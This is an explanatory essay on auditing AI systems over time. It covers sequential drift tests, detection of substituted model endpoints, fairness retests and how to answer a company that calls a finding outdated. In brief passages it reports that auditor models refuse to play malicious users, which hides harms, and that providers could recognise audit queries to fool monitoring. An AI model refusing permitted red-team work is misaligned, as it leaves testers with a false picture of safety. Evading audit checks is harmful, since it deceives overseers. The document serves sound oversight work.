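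How strongly a refusal of access suggests a serious problem depends on how often companies without one also refuse. Suppose half of all companies have a serious problem, and 60% of those refuse access, compared with 20% of the others. Three in four refusals then come from companies with a problem. If both groups refuse equally often because their lawyers turn down every request, a refusal is not evidence of a problem.

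The auditor should therefore withhold approval after any refusal that leaves a claim unsupported, whatever the reason. This follows from presuming non-compliance and requires no guess about motives. An adverse inference should need more, namely that the company also turned down a secure alternative that would have met its stated concern. For the retailer, the auditor could write:

> On 2 March the auditor asked for the tool's scores and recruiters' decisions for January and February. The retailer refused on 9 March, citing applicants' privacy. It also refused to let the auditor read the records at its offices with names removed. The auditor therefore withholds approval of the tool's effect on real applicants. Because the second refusal gave applicants no extra privacy, the auditor infers that the records would probably not have supported the retailer's claim of equal treatment.

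The retailer should be able to dispute this before publication, and an arbitrator may find that its concern was genuine. If the auditor never asked for the records, the report should include that fact too, so that readers don't blame the retailer for a gap in the auditor's plan.

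## Detecting changes between audits

An auditor with standing access can keep querying a system after the audit ends, and an outsider can often do the same through the public product. Neither can see the provider's servers, so they must infer from the answers whether the model has changed and whether the change affects the audit's finding. Answers also vary by chance, so an auditor who checks often enough will eventually see an apparent change even when the model is the same.

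### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm

Suppose the auditor runs a test every week at the 5% level, meaning that an unchanged system has a 5% chance of failing it. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The auditor could run each test at about the 0.1% level instead, which keeps the yearly risk below 5%. But this makes each test much less sensitive, and the auditor has to decide at the start how many tests to run.

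The same problem can arise within a single test. An auditor who plans 1,000 queries but checks the results after every 100, and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level, has a false-alarm rate well above 5%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values require a sample size fixed in advance, so peeking invalidates them.

### A test that stays valid at every look

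*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys tests that remain valid no matter when the auditor checks the results or stops testing. In these tests, an imaginary sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system still meets its limit. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the sceptic, who therefore can't expect to get richer. Large winnings are evidence against the claim.

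Let W be the sceptic's wealth. After each query,

new W = old W × S

where S is the payoff per unit staked. S can't be negative, and if the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1, whatever happened before. The resulting record of wealth is an e-process, which means that its expected value is at most 1 at whatever point the sceptic stops, as long as the claim is true. Ville's inequality then limits the risk of a false alarm:

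P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the system still meets its limit, the sceptic's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, whether the auditor looks once or every hour for ten years.

Suppose an auditor has certified that a chatbot gives harmful answers to no more than 2% of a defined set of prompts, and wants to detect a rise to 4%. For each answer, S is the probability of that result at a 4% failure rate divided by its probability at 2%. A harmful answer doubles the sceptic's wealth (0.04/0.02), and a harmless one reduces it by about 2% (0.96/0.98). At a true rate of 2%, the expected payoff is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair.

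If the rate rises to 4%, the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth grows on average by

0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per query. The alarm goes off at ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 380 queries on average from the change, if the sceptic's wealth is 1 at that point. At 100 queries a week, that is nearly four weeks.

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the guess for the new rate is wrong, but the speed of detection depends on that guess. If the rate rises only to 3%, the same bet needs about 3,800 queries to detect the change. The 2% should be the limit in the audit criterion, not an estimate from the March data. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), estimating the probabilities from a sample weakens the guarantee of a related method, which then holds only with high probability.

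### Why a long-running monitor has to restart

While the chatbot stays at 2%, the sceptic steadily loses money. The logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.0063 per query, so after 1,000 queries the sceptic typically has about 0.002 of the starting wealth left. If the rate then rises to 4%, the sceptic first has to win back those losses, so the alarm takes about 1,180 queries instead of 380, and this delay grows the longer the chatbot has stayed at 2%.

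The usual remedy is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which resets the sceptic's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below that. The delay then stays near 380 queries however long the quiet period was. But with unlimited top-ups, the sceptic's wealth will eventually reach 20 by luck, so the 5% guarantee no longer applies. In this example, a false alarm would occur roughly once every 3,000 to 4,000 queries, or more than once a year at 100 queries a week. Raising the threshold to 200 makes false alarms more than ten times rarer but increases the delay to about 670 queries, which seems worthwhile if every alarm leads to an expensive retest.

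This form of CUSUM requires the auditor to know the failure rate before the change and guess the rate after it. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the approach to cases where the auditor can't specify the distribution before or after the change. In effect, a new sceptic starts betting at every moment when the change might have happened, and the auditor combines their winnings. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that this method controls the average time until a false alarm.

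These guarantees fail if the data break the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through e-detectors, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the monitor, exactly as deployed, on data known to be clean. An auditor could do this by running the monitor for a month on an open-weight model hosted on their own computer. The paper also found that a badly chosen response to alarms can do more damage than the alarms themselves. An alarm should therefore trigger a retest rather than automatically withdraw the audit's approval.

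### When the auditor finds no failures

Some failures are so rare that the auditor may never see one. If n queries produce none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2%, 149 queries without a failure are enough.

For much rarer failures, clean results are weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the rate of dangerous answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a monthly check of 300 queries would still find none about 74% of the time. The auditor would do better to score answers on a scale, so that partial help with a dangerous request also affects the score, or to look for signs that the model itself has changed.

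### Is it still the same model?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might serve in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares about ten answers per prompt from an endpoint with the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts how often two answers have the same character in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the two sources probably differ. In simulations with 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models.

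They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original about as much as a different company's model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Anyone can rerun the test with the published code.

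In the tracking project that found 37 suspected changes, Chauvin and colleagues made such checks cheap enough to run every hour. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. In tests on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return those probabilities.

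In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected model changes using only the text of the answers. They searched for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog recording that the name of a Mistral model had been redirected to an entirely different model.

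These methods can't identify the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, accumulates evidence as an e-process and sets a new baseline after each alarm. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new software or lower precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight change in the randomness setting. After it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 set off an alarm, so an auditor could have learned almost nothing from another alarm there.

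Asking the provider may not help either. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about changes found by log-probability tracking. Two didn't reply, and two said they could not share details.

A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest hosts also differ in their randomness settings and hidden instructions. Those choices shift all of a host's answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever give. *API-TAIL* (2026) corrects for the shift and counts the odd answers that remain. On 26 real endpoints presumed honest, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute gave 10% of the answers, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

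In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, API-TAIL did not detect the substitution even with 400 requests. Gao and colleagues' test did not detect 10% substitution in any of the settings where API-TAIL's developers compared the two tests. The developers adapted that test themselves and mixed in the substitutes artificially, so the comparison may overstate their own method's advantage.

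| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Under $1 per test | Low power when few requests go to a substitute |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | The provider may recognise the query |
| Border inputs | A prompt with a near tie | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | The provider may recognise the query |
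| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights | Under $0.16 per test, plus some computing | May miss a close relative of the model |

The two cheapest methods use unusual queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise such queries and send only those to the real model. An auditor who suspects deliberate substitution should also use ordinary prompts. Even then, a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the provider serves the model faithfully, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions about Gao and colleagues' test.

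None of these tests works through the retailer's application form, which accepts a CV and returns a decision. The retailer would have to run them on the provider's service or give the auditor an access key. The contract should require one of these, because either takes little effort and could reveal the June switch within a day, even if the provider didn't announce it.

### From a difference to a harmful difference

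A new model may behave better than the old one on the property the auditor cares about, and a hardware change may not affect that property at all. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on a programming test and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) highlights methods that look only for performance-harming shifts, because benign shifts should not trigger costly interventions.

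*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that checks one behaviour at a time. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new models, and a scoring program rates each answer, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ and bets on the next batch. The auditor can set a tolerance so that the bets pay off in the long run only if the difference exceeds it.

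In one study, researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. A test for changes in toxicity caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. It raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time when comparing a model with itself. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, producing five more models. They set the test to tolerate a difference as large as one caused by changing the sampling settings, and it still caught all five. The most toxic of these had been trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. A company that updates its model for a harmless purpose may therefore still need to retest it for toxicity.

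But the test doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse. In a second experiment, it usually needed no more than 100 samples to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translated much better. The auditor therefore has to check whether a change is an improvement before calling it harmful. Richter and colleagues also acknowledge that their test may miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts don't trigger. The test needs answers from the old model, so an auditor should store plenty of them before the provider retires that model.

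For a fairness limit, the bet can include the direction. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, bet on the difference between a model's outputs for two groups and show how to add a tolerance. For the retailer, the payoff for each pair of one man and one woman would be

S = 1 + λ(m − w − 0.05)

where m and w are 1 if the tool shortlists that applicant and 0 if not, and λ is the fraction of wealth at stake. If the true gap is at most five points, S is 1 or less on average. With the 12-point gap after the June switch and the best choice of λ, about 0.14, the sceptic needs about 600 pairs to reach 20. At 50 pairs a day, that takes about 12 working days. Chugg and colleagues have their method learn λ from past results, so a real monitor would take somewhat longer.

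They compared this approach with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. On credit, census and health insurance data, the betting method kept false alarms below the chosen level and usually detected the unfair model soonest. Repeating permutation tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Making each test twice as strict as the last mostly solved that problem but delayed detection.

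The calculation for the retailer assumes that the men and women who apply are equally qualified. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that in credit scoring, a different mix of cases can change a model's measured performance. If the retailer starts advertising for warehouse staff in July, a new mix of applicants could change the gap even if the tool stays the same. The auditor can check by rerunning the matched CVs. If the gap on those CVs is still two points, the applicants have probably changed, not the tool.

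### Has the model changed, or the test?

The scoring program can change too. Richter and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an outside service whose operator could update it. If its scoring standards changed between two audits, an unchanged model would seem to have become more or less toxic.

Two controls can separate these cases. The auditor can rescore the saved March answers with the current program, and if the scores differ, the scoring has changed. The auditor can also rerun the whole test on an open-weight model whose files and software have not changed since March. If the results differ from March's by more than chance, something in the test has changed. Both controls take little effort once the auditor has saved the files.

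If both controls hold steady, the audited system has probably changed, but the change may not be in its model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of drift, including the documents a system retrieves, its tools and its rules for refusing requests. Auditors then need the company's version records to find the cause.

### Updates the company describes in advance

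Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask what an auditor can establish before a model changes. In their setup, the company tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the same gap between groups. Earlier researchers protected an audit by forbidding the company to change its model's answers on the audited cases, but Ajarra and Basu object that this effectively rules out any meaningful update.

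If the company lists N possible models, the number of decisions the auditor needs in order to estimate the gap and find one model that preserves it is at most of the order of

(18/ε²) ln(8N/δ)

where ε is the allowed error and δ the chance of exceeding it. With both at 0.05, a thousand models require about 86,000 decisions and a million models about 136,000. These figures are upper limits, and an auditor may need far fewer. In an experiment with 1,000 decisions, the error was 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 on student data.

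A long list of permitted models therefore adds little to the sample the auditor needs, but the method fails if the list is unrestricted. Ajarra and Basu prove that no sample is large enough if the permitted models could produce any pattern of decisions on any number of cases.

The result suits the retailer's agreed range of cut-off scores, 60 to 70, which contains only 11 versions of the tool if cut-offs are whole numbers. If the auditor kept the score of every CV, they could calculate the gap at each cut-off without sending new queries. Each interval has to be about 45% wider to allow for 11 comparisons, so the March interval of 0.6 to 3.4 points would become about 0 to 4, which is still within the limit.

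### AI agents that run audits

Auditors can hold only a limited number of test conversations by hand, but they can automate the work. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, plays the user over several turns and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the conversation. Once someone has written the instructions, an auditor can repeat hundreds of these tests after each release with little extra work.

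*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Petri with instructions to invent a new scenario each time, and a judge that scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. New scenarios are harder for a provider to train on, but two audits then never use the same test. If scores worsen between March and June, the auditor model may simply have generated harder scenarios. To measure a change, the auditor should rerun the March scenarios, and use new ones separately to look for new problems.

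Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge in that work. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of harm may neither test for it nor mark it down. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditor models, when asked to play malicious users, either refuse or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* proposes its own auditor as the remedy, but reading the transcripts is enough to check for refusals.

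Evidence on how often such agents are wrong is thin. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on human-AI collaboration, used an agent built on one company's model to check decisions by agents built on another's. The checking agent agreed with 90% of decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of decisions after full review. Each figure comes from 30 papers, so the true rates could plausibly be about 73% to 98% and 65% to 94%. The disagreements after full review arose because the checking agent couldn't open the papers. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was correct, since two agents can make the same mistake. The human checks were small and done by the researchers themselves.

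Even modest errors by a judge slow a monitor. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. When the true failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, the flagged rate rises only from 2.6% to 4.2%. The betting test then needs about 710 queries instead of 380. An auditor who doesn't know about the judge's errors and keeps betting against 2% also loses the guarantee on false alarms, because the flagged rate is above 2% before anything has changed.

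People therefore have to check a sample of the judge's scores against their own, including scores for conversations that the judge passed, and repeat this whenever either model changes. If they also plant known faults in a test model, an agent would have to find 29 out of 29 for them to be 95% confident that it catches more than 90% of such faults. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones.

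## Answering a company that calls a finding outdated

By the time an auditor publishes a finding, the company has often released a newer version of its system and can call the finding outdated. Companies used this reply before today's chatbots existed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit Gender Shades tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph in May 2017. They used portraits of members of parliament, nearly half of them women and nearly half darker-skinned.

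In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, and by about 30 percentage points for Megvii's Face++. Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit had left out, did worse than all three. Kairos misjudged 22.5% of darker-skinned women and Amazon 31.4%, although neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

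The first audit probably prompted some of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. But nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't show how quickly a company improves without an audit.

### Amazon's reply, point by point

Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded the day after the paper appeared. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* called the paper misleading and raised several objections.

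One of AWS's objections was that the researchers had used an outdated version of Amazon's Rekognition, which the company had improved significantly in November. This was true, and readers needed to know it. But AWS gave no error rate for the new version on the parliamentary portraits. It reported its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

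AWS's sample was large enough to reveal a gap like the one the audit found in August, so either the new version was much better or the photographs were easier. AWS published neither the photographs nor the error rates. It also sorted people by ethnicity, whereas the audit had sorted them by skin tone, and a group such as "South Asian" includes a wide range of skin tones. Settling the question required running the August and November versions on the same portraits. AWS controlled the software and the researchers had the portraits, so they would have had to cooperate.

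AWS also wrote that it had been unable to reproduce the paper's results. This doesn't fit well with the first objection, because if the August version never had the fault, the November update had nothing to repair. An auditor who gets both replies should ask the company which one it stands by.

AWS also complained that the researchers hadn't stated their confidence threshold. Rekognition gives a confidence score with each answer, and the researchers had counted whichever gender it rated more likely, however low the score. The threshold can greatly change the error rate. When IBM ran its own version of the test, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit, because it counted only answers with more than 99% confidence.

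However, a confidence threshold can hide a fault as well as correct for one. Suppose the software misjudges 170 of 1,000 darker-skinned women. If only 600 of the 1,000 results clear the threshold and 21 of those are wrong, the error rate falls from 17% to 3.5%, but the other 400 women get no usable answer. If nearly all results for lighter-skinned men clear the threshold, the disparity has shifted from wrong answers to missing ones. Amazon's post gave only one threshold, 99% for facial recognition, and didn't mention one for the company's own test of gender classification.

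Finally, AWS distinguished facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, from facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. This distinction fairly limits the finding, because an error rate for guessing gender doesn't measure how often the police would identify the wrong suspect, but it doesn't rebut the finding about gender. AWS also reported zero false matches in a test of recognition, which is irrelevant to whether the product misclassified women's gender.

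### A test of election answers

The settings objection came up again before the US midterms in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters commonly type into Google. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

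NPR covered the results in a story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic told NPR that the testers had run part of their tests through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards might therefore not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers separately and found them comparable (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

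Neither reply settles the matter. Anthropic knows which safeguards its API lacks, so it could have named them instead of saying that some "may" have been off. "Comparable" should also come with a number. Suppose the testers put 30 questions to Claude both ways and counted ten errors through the API and nine on the web, mostly on the same questions. The website's safeguards could still lower the error rate by 15 points or more without the test detecting it. With 300 questions, and 100 errors through the API and 94 on the web, the testers could rule out a benefit of more than about seven points. They should also test both routes on the same day and have people score the answers without knowing which route each came from.

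Companies had made the same objection two years earlier. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on an API test of five models in 2024, Meta called the analysis "meaningless", saying the public would use its Meta AI assistant, not the model offered to developers. Proof News replied that developers build apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the tested models without knowing it. Both can be right, but it is a mistake to publish a finding about the API as a finding about the website, so the access route belongs in the headline as well as the record.

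Anthropic was also changing Claude at the time. In mid-October it announced that Claude would use official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). The testers dated their sample only as "October", so readers can't tell whether it came before or after that change. If the testers had given the day, readers would know whether Anthropic could also argue that it had since fixed the fault.

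Anthropic had earlier tested two of its models with over 600 prompts about the midterms and found that they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude usually looked for current information, but a model can search and still report the wrong deadline.

The company's evidence can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed one week of conversations and found that 0.51% of those in the United States were about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, a figure Anthropic also gave NPR, whose reporter had coaxed Claude into listing candidates. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day the share about elections or voting was above 5%, and people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in minor contests. A company that rebuts a finding with usage figures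 should therefore state when they were collected, just as an auditor should date a test.

### Five claims that need different evidence

"Outdated" can mean at least five things, and an auditor should ask the company to choose before answering.

| The company's claim | What would establish it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The version is gone | A dated notice of retirement or redirection, and version labels in the logs | The provider; the deployer for its own logs |
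| Users get a different configuration | The settings in the test and in the live product, and the same cases run through both | The auditor has the test settings; the company has the live ones |
| The fault is fixed | A description of the repair, and a retest with original and fresh cases | The company has the description; anyone with access can retest |
| The criteria have changed | Dated texts of the old and new rules | Whoever wrote the rules, though many are public |
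| The test is obsolete | Leaked cases, wrong answer keys, or a new output format that the test can't score | The provider for training data; the auditor for the test |

The claim that the audited version is gone is the easiest for a company to prove, but it settles the least because the successor may have the same fault. In Facchini's audits, every successor still favoured founders from elite universities. If the version is gone, the auditor can no longer write about it in the present tense.

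An obsolete test undermines the old finding only if the trouble, such as a wrong answer key, already existed when the auditor ran it.

Sometimes a product changes so much that a sound test no longer applies. While States United's *AI and Elections* was studying voters' questions, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, on or around 2 February 2026. A scale for rating written advice can't rate a list of links. But Google would have needed more evidence to call this an improvement, since the lists did not consistently direct voters to official sites. When the researchers asked Google AI about the change, its answer attributed the change partly to an effort to reduce errors. A chatbot's account of its own redesign is not evidence, so the auditor would need to ask Google.

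### When the company rewrites the rule

Changing the criteria can make a fault disappear even if the system stays the same. If the city raised its limit from 5 points to 15, a hiring tool with a 12-point gap would go from failing to passing.

Companies can do this with rules they write for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new capability level before it had adequate safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

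Suppose a company has the same two policies, and in January 2026 an auditor finds that it trained a more powerful model without the safeguards its policy required. In March the company replies that its policy no longer requires a pause. The reply is correct, and the auditor can't accuse the company of breaking its current rules. But the finding stands because the old version was in force in January. The competitors may be why the company changed the rule, but they don't affect whether it followed the rule while it was in force.

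The auditor should publish two verdicts, one under the rule in force at the time of the test and one under the current rule. If only the second is favourable, readers can see that the rule changed without any change in conduct. They may still decide that the new rule is better.

The evidence is easy to get if the company keeps its old policies online. Anthropic does, and lists the date each took effect. It provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, so anyone who wants to see how the pause commitment disappeared has to compare that version with the previous one themselves. An auditor should save a copy of the rules on the first day of testing in case the company doesn't keep one.

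### Reply, retest, publish both

Most of these disputes would be shorter if the auditor and the company had agreed beforehand how to handle them. Gender Shades offers a model, adapted from how security researchers disclose software flaws. The paper went to the three audited companies on 19 December 2017 and became public on 9 February 2018. IBM supplied results for its updated software, and Buolamwini presented them alongside the original ones.

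The auditor first sends the company a draft for factual review, with the dates, the settings and a few example test cases, but withholds the other test cases. The company may correct facts and attach a reply, but it may not veto the conclusion.

The review needs a deadline because the finding could go out of date while the company checks it. The companies in Gender Shades had 52 days. If a system changes at random, six times a year on average, there is only a 43% chance that the finding still describes the current version after 52 days, even if the auditor sends the draft on the last day of testing. A deadline of ten working days raises that chance to 79% and should leave enough time to check facts.

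If the company reports a change, the auditor retests the current version with the original cases to see whether the result has changed, and with new cases to see whether the repair works beyond the examples the company has already seen. The auditor then publishes both results next to the first finding, whatever they are.

This retest should not delay publication. Otherwise a company could release a small update at the end of every review and postpone the finding indefinitely. If the retest isn't ready, the auditor can publish on the agreed day and state that the system has changed and a retest is under way.

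Rules in other fields already require retesting after a fix or a significant change. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to fix exploitable weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which a tester tries to break into their systems, and then to repeat the testing to verify the fix. US safety rules require makers of children's products to have an outside laboratory retest a product after a material change in its design or manufacture. If the change affects only one component, they may have that component alone retested.

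In both cases the maker has to produce evidence that the changed product is safe, and the change itself doesn't count as evidence. The product rule also suggests how to keep AI retests small. If a deployer has edited only its filters, the auditor can repeat only the tests that depend on them.

The security rule is harder to apply to bias findings. One successful break-in proves that a security hole exists, and the tester can repeat the attack after the repair. A bias finding is a difference between rates, so equal treatment of one pair of CVs is almost no evidence that the bias is gone. The auditor needs a new sample large enough to estimate the difference with a narrow confidence interval.

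### Who has to prove what

The auditor has to prove the original finding with records that someone else can check. A company shouldn't have to disprove an accusation that gives no date, settings or sample size. Once the original finding is proven, an auditor who says the fault still exists needs evidence from the current system, and a company that says the fault is gone needs evidence of that. If neither has any, the finding still describes the system on the test date, but whether the fault remains is an open question.

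It makes sense to give the company this part of the burden because it knows what it changed, can open the system for a retest, and gains most from the answer. A small deployer may not know what its provider changed, but it only has to let the auditor rerun the test, not explain the cause.

Companies can fairly object that real repairs deserve credit. In August 2018, anyone who still quoted 20.8% as the error rate of Microsoft's current product would have misled people badly. A rule that treats a repaired system like an unrepaired one also gives companies less reason to spend money on repairs. Auditors can also be slow, or may prefer the headline they already have. AWS complained that the researchers had not acknowledged or accepted its offers to work together on the results.

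But the 2018 figures also show why the credit should come after a retest. If all three companies had replied that their old versions were outdated, all three would have been correct. Readers could learn only from a repeat of the same test that Microsoft's fault had nearly disappeared while about half of IBM's error rate remained.

Repeated tests can also help bring about a fix. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, the third study in a series, credits the research with substantially improving Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. AlgorithmWatch was judging its own influence, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The study also reports that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots. Any fixes to those chatbots would have been harder to confirm.

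An auditor can also credit a repair in stages. Once the company has described its repair and granted access, the auditor should mark the finding "repair reported, not yet retested" within a day or two. If the auditor hasn't started the retest within 20 working days, the company should be able to bring in another independent auditor immediately. If a company reports a repair but refuses access, the auditor would only publish its reply.

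### One dispute from finding to closure

In the version of the retailer's story where the tool fails in March, it shortlists only the man in 300 of the 2,000 pairs of CVs and only the woman in 60. The gap is 12.0 points, far above the limit of five.

The auditor sends the retailer a draft on 11 May and asks for a reply by 25 May. The retailer replies on 22 May that the finding is outdated. It encloses the provider's notice that a new model replaced the old one on 18 May, and says it has instructed the new model to treat men and women alike. The auditor accepts that the old version is gone, marks the repair as reported by the retailer, and publishes on 8 June with the reply attached.

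The retest runs from 9 to 12 June. On the original CVs the gap has shrunk to 3.0 points, and the retailer asks the auditor to close the finding. But on 2,000 new pairs with different first names, the gap is 7.0 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two sets less than once in a thousand tries.

An engineer at the retailer had copied the first names from the draft report's appendix into a new instruction that told the model to treat those names alike. The engineer may have meant well, but the repair worked mainly for the names in the test. The auditor was partly to blame for printing every name in the draft.

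The retailer then makes a better repair by removing names from all CVs before the model sees them. It also objects, correctly, that the auditor's test is now obsolete. Without names, the two CVs in each pair are identical, so the test would find no gap however biased the model was. The auditor writes 2,000 new pairs in which other details indicate the applicant's sex, such as captaining a women's or a men's rowing team. Between 6 and 8 July, the tool shortlists only the man in 120 pairs and only the woman in 70. The whole confidence interval for the gap is below five points, so the auditor closes the finding on 10 July and publishes every result.

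| Test dates | System | CV pairs | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 March | Old model | Original | 12.0 | 10.2 to 13.8 |
| 9–12 June | New model, new instruction | Original | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 9–12 June | New model, new instruction | Fresh first names | 7.0 | 5.4 to 8.6 |
| 6–8 July | New model, names removed | Other signs of sex | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 |

(The intervals treat the pairs as independent, as before.)

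The retailer can now advertise that its tool met the limit in July, but not that it cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5, because the two figures come from different tests. To measure the improvement, the auditor would have to run the July pairs on the March system, but the provider didn't keep a copy.

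## Keeping auditors independent and tests reliable

An auditor who returns after every change may become less willing to criticise people they have come to know, and the company may become familiar enough with the tests to pass them without improving the system. Both problems became more pressing this autumn, when two AI developers agreed to let outside evaluators work alongside their own staff.

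### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to the step without waiting for its competitors.

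Krywko reported that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

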